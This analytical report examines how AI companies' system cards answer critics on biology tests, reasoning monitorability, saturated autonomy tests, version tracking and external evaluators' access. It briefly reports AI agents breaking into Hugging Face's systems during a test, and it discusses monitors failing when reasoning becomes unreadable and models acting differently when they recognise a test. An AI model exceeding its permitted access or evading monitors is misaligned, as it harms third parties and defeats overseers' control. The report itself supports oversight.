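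A survey of what companies had published about their models up to early 2025 found that few reported test results both with and without mitigations. The survey praised OpenAI's o1 card for comparing the two in detail. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models, without defining "low", and did not report how the finished product performed. Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5 and wrote that it refused more often than earlier models, but gave no rate. Meta's public account of its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that did not make clear which version it referred to.

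Bowen and colleagues tried to estimate both knowledge and compliance themselves for four models. To measure knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with 10–15%, or roughly four to six requests. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, so these results suggest that OpenAI needed better refusals for GPT-4o and better protection against theft and jailbreaks for o1. With only 39 requests, the figures are rough, and Bowen and colleagues present them as an illustration.

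A company might object that it needs only one of the two results. If the model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals don't matter much, and if it reliably refuses, its hidden abilities may not matter either. This would explain why Anthropic and Google each reported only one kind of test, even if neither wanted to hide the other result. Bowen and colleagues reply that the missing result still helps a company plan. Weak refusals are harmless in a model that can't do anything dangerous, but the company should find out about them before it trains a more capable one. Their reply is convincing for internal planning, but the case for publication is weaker. They accept that a company could give sensitive results to a government body and tell the public only whether the model crossed a threshold.

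Later cards contain some of what critics asked for. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of nine companies' documentation, describes two examples. In its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported how refusal rates had changed since Gemini 3 Pro. This partly answers the complaint about Gemini 1.5, but the change alone doesn't show the rates themselves. A two-point change, for example, could be from 4% to 6% or from 70% to 72%. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave some dangerous-capability scores as the highest that any of several internal versions achieved, including versions without safeguards. This is sensible for a worst-case estimate, but readers can't use it to work out how effective the safeguards are.

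There is little sign that the 2025 request caused any of this. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with and without most of its safety measures in 2023, and Anthropic was already testing low-refusal models. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice also proposed that developers compare a model's risk with and without mitigations, so a company that starts doing so may be responding to regulators.

### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

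Critics have complained about the biology tests since at least 2024. That year Luca Righetti, now a researcher at the think tank GovAI, criticised model reports for not consistently comparing the model's score with human performance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), including Righetti, cite this criticism and turn it and many others into a checklist. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at frontier AI companies.

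STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Relevance:** the danger that the test relates to, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" that danger, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction:** the number and type of questions, how the scoring works, and who or what does the grading.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the mitigations active during the test, and what the testers did to get the model's best performance.
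- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people perform on the test, or why the developer could not make that comparison and what it used instead.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion and its evidence, what would have changed the conclusion, predictions about future performance, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

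STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test with thorough documentation would still score highly. It also anticipates the objection that details could help terrorists, and suggests that developers leave out sensitive details but show them to an independent body, which would then vouch for them in the card.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of the checklist's creators, later applied it to the documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each test met at least partly. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. No test in the Opus 4 card met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

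These scores may make reporting look harder than it is. Of the 23 criteria in their summary (some of the 28 are alternatives to each other), 16 had been met in some form by at least one company. On one virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score but no confidence intervals. A company could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying its rivals. None of the three had met the other seven, which included example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion.

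Some of the gaps affect what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its biology and chemistry scores looked like steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The missing figures were the ones most likely to alarm people, which fits the defensive account. But anyone could look them up in published papers, so leaving them out would have done little to hide them.

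The o3 card could also mislead, though OpenAI had less reason to know it. On the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published the card.

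Reed and colleagues sent their draft scores to the companies' safety teams and asked for objections, so the developers knew about the gaps by October 2025. A response might appear in Anthropic's next flagship cards. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the Opus 4 card as highly detailed on biology and chemistry, with more than ten evaluations. The best guide to the February 2026 card, on Claude Opus 4.6, is *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a long review by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who goes through new system cards section by section. It quotes many of the card's findings. Both cards refer to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), which require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous.

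| STREAM item | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results that would rule a danger in or out | A threshold for individual tests, but no clear account of how they combine | Opus 4.6 met or crossed every ASL-3 threshold except one; Anthropic considered the automated ASL-4 tests largely uninformative |
| Human comparison | Yes, for example on the virology test | Yes, for example 14% for biology PhDs and 60% for the model on a test of creative biology |
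| What would have changed the conclusion | No concrete conditions | Anthropic warned that the margin was narrowing, but critics could still dispute where the line was |

The 2026 card also contains another STREAM item, Anthropic's prediction that later models would be harder to clear. The evidence has changed more than the reporting, which seems about as open as before. The model did so well on the automated tests that Anthropic relied more on expert opinion and on a trial in which people planned a biology project with or without the model's help. STREAM's first version covers neither, so a company could follow it fully and still leave its most important evidence almost unexplained.

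The trial shows why it would help to state in advance what result would change the conclusion. Participants with access to the model did about twice as well as those without it. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards is "substantial" help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic noted in the card that experts broadly judged no single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Mowshowitz, reviewing the card, said that some people would call a doubling substantial. Both points are reasonable, and a threshold announced before the trial would have largely settled the disagreement.

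Mowshowitz raised a similar objection in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Opus 5 appeared slightly better at virology than Anthropic's more powerful Mythos 5, yet Anthropic gave it lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, which belongs to the same generation as Mythos 5. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. Mowshowitz answered that a competent user would notice the model idling for hours in an expensive experiment and step in. He is right that a test of danger should assume a capable user, which is also why STREAM asks for details of elicitation. It is less clear how much difference better prompting would have made.

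### Can outsiders tell whether a model's reasoning is readable?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the method fails if the text becomes unreadable or the model does its real reasoning elsewhere. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) asked developers to report five indicators of whether monitoring still works. They then audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and gave all three companies the same scores.

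| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Score for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Several tests of whether the text reflects what the model actually computed | Partial |
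| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | Full |

Uplift is the difference between two results. In an invented example, a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts when it sees only a model's actions and 85 when it can also read the model's reasoning, an uplift of 25 points. If the results for the next model are 60 and 65, the uplift falls to 5 points because reading the reasoning has become much less useful. If they are 80 and 85, the uplift is also 5 points, but because the monitor has become better at judging actions. A developer therefore has to publish both results as well as the difference.

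Davies and Bearman identify OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) as the first to report uplift as part of a standard release. OpenAI published it on 5 March 2026 and reported uplift again for later models, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. An earlier version of the audit, by Davies and Oliver Guest, first circulated in July, so it can't have caused OpenAI to start. However, other researchers had been calling for developers to preserve readable reasoning since at least July 2025.

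On naturalness, the critics' request may even have moved closer to what a developer was already measuring. In the July version, Davies and Guest asked developers to report what proportion of the reasoning was human language. The November version replaced this with the 0–4 scale, which comes from a 2025 paper that Davies and Bearman list among Google DeepMind's research. Davies and Bearman credit Google with reporting readability in line with their proposed measure in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon. That reporting is useful for readers, but it shouldn't count as a developer doing what critics asked.

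OpenAI did publish an unwelcome result in the Astra card, which reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, compared with earlier models. The disclosure drew criticism from journalists and a US senator. The absorption account predicts that OpenAI would publish such a result, whereas a company concerned only with its reputation had an obvious reason to leave it out. The disclosure helped outsiders see the problem, but OpenAI still released the model.

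The audit's scores are coarse. All three companies score "partial" for faithfulness, but Anthropic and OpenAI report faithfulness tests with their models, while Google DeepMind mostly discusses the subject in separate research. A "full" for uplift doesn't make the companies' results comparable, because they use different tasks, conditions and measures. Davies and Bearman left the choice of test to developers, partly on the advice of researchers, some of whom worked at frontier labs. That makes the request easier to meet and harder to game, but it makes the results harder to compare. Most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat, so Davies and Bearman recommend another audit by people with deeper access.

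### The autonomy tests

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to show that a model fell short of this level, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of them that the company called them saturated. One task measured how much a model could speed up a piece of software. The threshold for that task was a 300-fold speedup, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental set-up.

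Anthropic turned to a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Mowshowitz wrote that the company's process was "breaking down" and that it was making the decision on "vibes". He thought Opus 4.6 was probably below the threshold and supported its release, but he objected that this method would not reliably catch a later model that exceeded it.

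The card gives enough detail to show how fragile the result was. At first, 11 of the 16 employees said that a replacement was unlikely, 3 said it was likely with improvements, and 2 said that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic had a reason to ask, since some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with what they had said. But nobody asked the other eleven whether they had been too confident, so the check could only make the result more reassuring.

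METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the same survey because Anthropic also used it in a risk report published separately from the card. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and several months of public use.

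The lowest answer on the survey was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have found nobody who expected the model to reach the threshold. METR asked for an option below 1%, or for employees to be able to write in any percentage. It also recommended a larger sample and more neutral wording, because employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether ASL-4 applied.

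METR obtained, or at least expected, one small correction. Anthropic had written in the risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the statement was inaccurate, then removed the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording. The change would be minor, but it is hard to think of a reason for it other than METR's objection.

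Anthropic's broader step was to make the decision depend less on the tests. It had committed to writing a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself, for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and to holding each report to the standard that applies at AI R&D-4. The company said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. This is a sensible precaution, because mistakes in the tests do less harm if the company already acts as though the model has crossed the threshold. But Mowshowitz noted in an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, that Anthropic already expected to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy when it released Opus 4.5, so the commitment was not a reply to his complaint about the next model. The commitment also leaves the same problem at the following threshold, AI R&D-5, where a model could dramatically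 speed up AI progress.

In July, Mowshowitz wrote that the autonomy tests were now "fully saturated" and that he saw "no signs of fixing this". Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 and therefore stayed below the thresholds that Mythos 5 had not reached. Mowshowitz accepted that reasoning, but it means that any mistake in assessing Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Anthropic told readers that the old autonomy tests no longer worked, while a defensive company could have kept publishing the scores without the warning. Anthropic had not solved the problem, as better tests are difficult to build.

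### Does the card describe the model people are using?

Companies often change a model after release. They may train it further, adjust its filters or rewrite its hidden instructions, so its behaviour may change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine companies that offer their own models to programmers. They found that an outsider could not confirm that any of the nine was serving the model described in its safety tests.

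The critics' main example is OpenAI's GPT-5. Its card gives detailed safety scores for two types of model, "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can request a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the card doesn't identify which version the scores are for. An auditor who found that GPT-5 refused fewer harmful requests than the card reports would not know whether OpenAI had made a mistake or the model had changed. OpenAI used the same kind of undated label, "gpt-5.4-thinking", in its March 2026 card.

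Developers often change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months, which it documented in its release notes. But none of the companies in the study disclosed which dated version its public chatbot was using at a given time.

Anthropic came closest to what Abraham and Bucknall wanted. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, the model names that programmers use refer to fixed versions, and Anthropic stated in the Opus 4.7 card that it had tested the final released version. But some of the scores are the maximum across several internal versions, and outsiders can't check that the model behind a name is the one Anthropic tested.

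Developers could easily fix part of this problem by naming a dated version in the card, which takes one line. Proving that they really serve that version is harder. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, shows that stable versions are practical. It identifies each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents, so a tester can return to exactly the same one later. But a developer that runs its own secret model would also report its own hash, and outsiders would have to trust it or send in an auditor.

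Independent testers could look for changes in behaviour, but the terms of service hinder them. Six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or have broader rules against using the service to compete, which might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest. They also want companies to disclose changes to filters, hidden instructions and other parts of the system, and to repeat safety tests after a large shift in behaviour.

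One person assigned the scores in this study, and the co-author then checked the evidence. A second scorer might have disagreed about partial cases such as Anthropic's. The finding that no company offers a complete link is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples. They published their request only in August 2026, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a response as a refusal.

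### What happened to each request

The last column gives the best evidence, such as timing or a close match, that a request influenced the developer.

| Request | Date | Response | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare biology scores with human performance | 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic did so on a virology test in spring 2025; Google did not | Timing only |
| Report results before and after mitigations | March 2025 | OpenAI had already done so; Google and Anthropic later published parts of what critics wanted | Weak timing, since some of the practice came first |
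| Follow STREAM when reporting biology and chemistry tests | August 2025 | Anthropic met some items in February 2026, including a human comparison it had also given in 2025 | Weak timing |
| Report five indicators of readable reasoning | July 2026, revised in November | Three developers fully disclose one and partly disclose four | None for uplift, which OpenAI reported first; timing at most for the others |
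| Replace the saturated autonomy tests | February 2026 | Mowshowitz saw no sign of a fix in July; Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports | None |
| Correct the claim about the staff survey | April 2026 | METR expected Anthropic to revise it | Close match, if Anthropic made the change |
| Let outsiders link a card to the model in use | August 2026 | None of nine companies did so fully when the study appeared | None, and too early to expect much |

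## What do external evaluators add to a card, and who controls what they say?

Most of the test results discussed so far came from developers testing their own models. A card can also include findings from an external evaluator, which has less reason to want the model released. The value of those findings depends on the terms the evaluator works under, which the developer can heavily influence. OpenAI's cards now include more of what outsiders recommend than they used to. Developers have been slower to give up control over publication, and the clearest concession so far came in October 2026.

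### From a name to a finding

In the GPT-4 card of March 2023, OpenAI named the Alignment Research Center and summarised the result of its test for self-replication. OpenAI disclosed more in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), where it named three outside reviewers, said how many recommendations they had made, described the changes it had made in response and explained why it had rejected some of the advice.

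A similar change is harder to trace at Anthropic and Google. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a starting point by scoring 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators, on how well each report explained the circumstances of its tests. A report got 0 on an item for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The table gives some of the scores for one late-2024 document from each company.

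| Document | Who the evaluators were | Their access and resources | How they were chosen and paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3 card | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's o1 card | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 paper | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Google's paper had the highest average score of all 20 reports, but Staufer and colleagues allowed evaluators' backgrounds to be anonymous, so a report could score well without naming anyone. When testers are unnamed, readers can't ask them whether the summary of their work is fair. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, Google DeepMind still frequently mentioned outside assessments without typically saying who had done them. PauseAI had complained about the same omission with Gemini 2.5.

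The clearest change at Anthropic since 2024 is that METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, have both published reviews of the company's risk reports, which are separate from its system cards.

External evaluators share the blame with developers for missing context. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and the UK AI Security Institute, and all seven scored 0 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Confidentiality agreements might explain some of this, but an evaluator can usually say who paid for its work.

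### The gpt-oss review

The review of gpt-oss-120b is the best-documented case of outsiders changing the evidence in a card. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI can't take it back. To simulate what an attacker might do, OpenAI trained two versions before the release, one to comply with unsafe requests and do well at biology, and the other to do well at hacking. It concluded that neither reached "High", a threshold in its safety framework.

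OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and an individual expert, Daniel Kang, to review this method. They received a draft research paper, unpublished details about the training data, and results from an older model, o4-mini, that OpenAI had trained in the same way. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

METR made 17 recommendations and later published its own count of how many OpenAI had implemented. STREAM uses "elicitation" to mean the effort to get a model's best performance.

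| Type of recommendation | Implemented, of all | Implemented, of those METR called high-urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 1 | None made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

Several of the changes made it more likely that OpenAI would get an unwelcome result. For example, METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It recommended training the attacker's version on material closer to this test. OpenAI added biology procedures to the training data, with errors inserted by another model, o3. This made lack of practice a less convincing explanation if the retrained model still did badly.

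OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, a new test of the same skill. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. The procedures were not available online, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers in its training data. Twelve experts with PhDs also took the test to provide a human comparison.

These changes came before the release, so they could affect OpenAI's decision as well as its description of that decision. Someone who reads a finished card can at best influence the next one. The evidence that outsiders caused the changes is unusually good, since OpenAI acknowledged their influence and the changes closely match their requests. But OpenAI chose these reviewers and asked for their advice, so the episode is weaker evidence of how it responds to uninvited criticism.

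SecureBio also tested the model itself. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio found that the attacker's version generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1, then considered the strongest openly available model, but worse than OpenAI's own o3. This was awkward, because OpenAI wanted to know whether the release would add to the dangerous biological abilities already available to everyone. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons with two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that they were competitive with gpt-oss. Including the newer models was reasonable, but OpenAI wrote the one paragraph in the card that covers SecureBio's finding, and the reassuring part of it comes from OpenAI's own comparisons.

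### Why the counts differ

METR's table adds up to 8 implemented recommendations, but METR also wrote that OpenAI had indicated in the card that it incorporated 9 of the 17. The 9-of-17 figure is not in the card. OpenAI reported in the card that the three reviewers had submitted 22 recommendations in total and that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency.

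The difference between 8 and 9 most likely comes from a disagreement about one item. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and it considered this request only partly met. OpenAI listed a clarification of its criteria among the recommendations it had implemented. Counting that item as implemented brings METR's total to 9. METR may instead have confused its own total with the 9 high-urgency items in the card, but this seems less likely because OpenAI had told METR directly which recommendations it adopted.

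The totals don't fit together either. If 17 of the 22 recommendations were METR's, the other two reviewers made 5. But METR labelled only 6 of its own as high-urgency, so the other 6 of the 12 high-urgency items would have to come from those 5 recommendations. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions. For example, if METR and SecureBio made the same suggestion and only SecureBio called it urgent, OpenAI could have counted it once, as urgent. The card doesn't list every recommendation with the reviewer who made it, so readers can't check this or calculate how many of each reviewer's suggestions OpenAI accepted.

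OpenAI explained three of its 11 refusals, all of them of high-urgency items:

- A reviewer wanted every test to use a set-up in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- A reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
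- A reviewer wanted a comparison with OpenAI's closed models that would show how much their refusals held them back. OpenAI answered that those models already rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in most of the tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

These answers are specific enough for a critic to dispute. The model is public, so a critic who doubts the first answer can run the test with more attempts. For the other eight refusals, the card gives neither the recommendation nor the reason. METR did receive reasons for the refusals that concerned it, so OpenAI had already written at least some of the explanations it left out.

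### The threshold OpenAI didn't publish

METR's unfinished item was arguably the most important one, because the card's main conclusion is that the model did not reach High. Readers can check the scores, but they can't check that conclusion without knowing what counts as High.

How close gpt-oss came to the High threshold depends on how many tests a model has to pass. On a virology test, the models in OpenAI's comparison all beat the average human score of 40%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, they beat a score that only a fifth of the experts exceeded (63%), but not the score experts reached by consensus (80%). They fell short of the median expert score of 42% on ProtocolQA and the strong-expert score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. gpt-oss was clearly below the threshold if a model has to beat strong experts on every test to count as High, but it would have been a close call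 if two of the four were enough.

METR pointed out that o3, which was already close to the threshold, had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. That one test might therefore have decided how OpenAI classified a model.

When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI said it used "a holistic process" that took account of test results, ways the model might cause harm, and safeguards. METR asked again after OpenAI published its research paper, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. The two answers are compatible, since a company can set thresholds beforehand and still weigh other evidence, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the thresholds had constrained the decision.

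OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason to hesitate, since tests change and a published threshold can quickly become outdated. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, for instance, overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to retest them all. METR acknowledged this difficulty and suggested as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. This would not require OpenAI to reveal anything dangerous.

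OpenAI was therefore willing to change its tests but reluctant to disclose how it judged the results. The absorption account fits the willingness, and the defensive account fits the reluctance. Improving a test takes money and a little time, while publishing a threshold limits what the company can do with its next model.

### What METR could examine and publish

Before the review, OpenAI set guidelines that allowed only recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about mitigations, which helps explain why METR made one and why OpenAI did not implement it.

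A deadline like this makes the advice more useful before a launch, but it excludes advice about any problem that takes a month to fix. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's scenario, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. A reader who sees METR's name in the card might easily assume METR had approved the release.

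METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR said it did not change its conclusions afterwards but made one material edit. Its discussion of the missing threshold criteria had mentioned differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this mention because it considers the content of unpublished drafts confidential.

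Rules against quoting drafts are common, and people write worse drafts if they expect strangers to quote them. But the removed passage was about the point on which METR was least satisfied. Readers can't tell whether the draft contained a clearer threshold that OpenAI later deleted or just a clumsy sentence that somebody improved. They know about the edit only because METR disclosed it and OpenAI, to its credit, approved a text that included the disclosure.

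METR's statement that its conclusions stayed the same deserves some weight, since a false statement would damage its reputation and the published review is openly critical on the threshold question. But the statement doesn't cover effects that occur before publication. An evaluator that hopes for another contract might phrase a criticism gently in the first draft, so the developer would have no need to ask for changes.

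### What the frameworks promise

As of December 2025, none of 12 AI companies had committed in their safety frameworks to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, and all 12 companies scored 0% on this one.

A company could improve on many of the other criteria by copying a competitor, but on non-interference there was nobody to copy. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, while the median was 18%. The study covers written policies, not conduct, so a company that scored 0% on non-interference might never have suppressed a finding. But without a public promise, an evaluator that wants to publish an awkward finding has to rely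 on its contract.

Outsiders seldom see the contracts between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that the two sides nearly always negotiate them privately, case by case, and that the terms cover scope, access and the right to publish. They describe public reporting as inconsistent between companies and within them. Some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and many omit their methods. Evaluators often have a few weeks or less for their work, and they depend on the developer's goodwill for future access.

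Several contributors to this paper work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. They know the contracts better than most people, but their organisations would benefit from the extra access and auditing the paper recommends. Reuters' reporting also supports the concern about publication rights. In October 2026 its article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited a Reuters report from earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

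### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, much as Meta warned in 2022, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive.

Trade secrets are a harder case because the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and important for judging risk. For example, a training method might make a model more capable and also teach it to hide its mistakes. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and companies told Reuters that this overlap had led to disputes and redactions.

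Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have some reasons to withhold information, but think these fall well short of explaining all the gaps in what companies publish. They propose, much as STREAM does, that auditors read the full text and tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable. The developer would then no longer be the only judge of what should be secret, but the evaluator could still lose access next time.

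METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an evaluator can have confidential access to a company and still criticize it publicly. As described earlier, METR called part of Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate and objected to a statement about a staff survey. Brundage and colleagues count another of the reviews, on the risk of sabotage by the model, among the first audits of AI companies to meet the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Anthropic says METR carried out several such reviews in the year to October 2026. Anthropic kept inviting METR back, which suggests that it wanted more than a respectable name in its documents.

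### Evaluators inside the companies

During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

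This argument also applies to the external sections of system cards. If an evaluator receives only the version the developer plans to release, its findings can be accurate and still miss what happened during training. Apollo Research wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from such a policy, but the Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for its point.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring evaluators into the company in this way, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced it had begun giving METR this access. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment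 teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Anthropic said it can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. If this works as described, it is a large improvement on the terms METR had from OpenAI for gpt-oss.

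The other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights. Starting with limited access is understandable for security reasons, but it also means SecureBio is asking for better terms while it judges the company's work.

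An evaluator with complete access and full publication rights could still be reluctant to upset a large client. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

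OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms vary. METR will examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards), but it sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

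Apollo Research has published its terms in the most detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule about conversations with staff is more restrictive. Suppose an employee tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also gives the company some control over testimony that might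 embarrass it, although a refusal would attract attention.

| | METR on gpt-oss, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Draft paper, unpublished details, a one-hour session | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams, with some exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI chooses which staff |
| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the text | No veto on findings about risk; narrow redactions | Redactions for confidentiality; staff testimony needs confirmation |
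| Openness about limits | METR disclosed the edit OpenAI requested | METR can challenge redactions publicly | Apollo Research can explain redactions and refusals |

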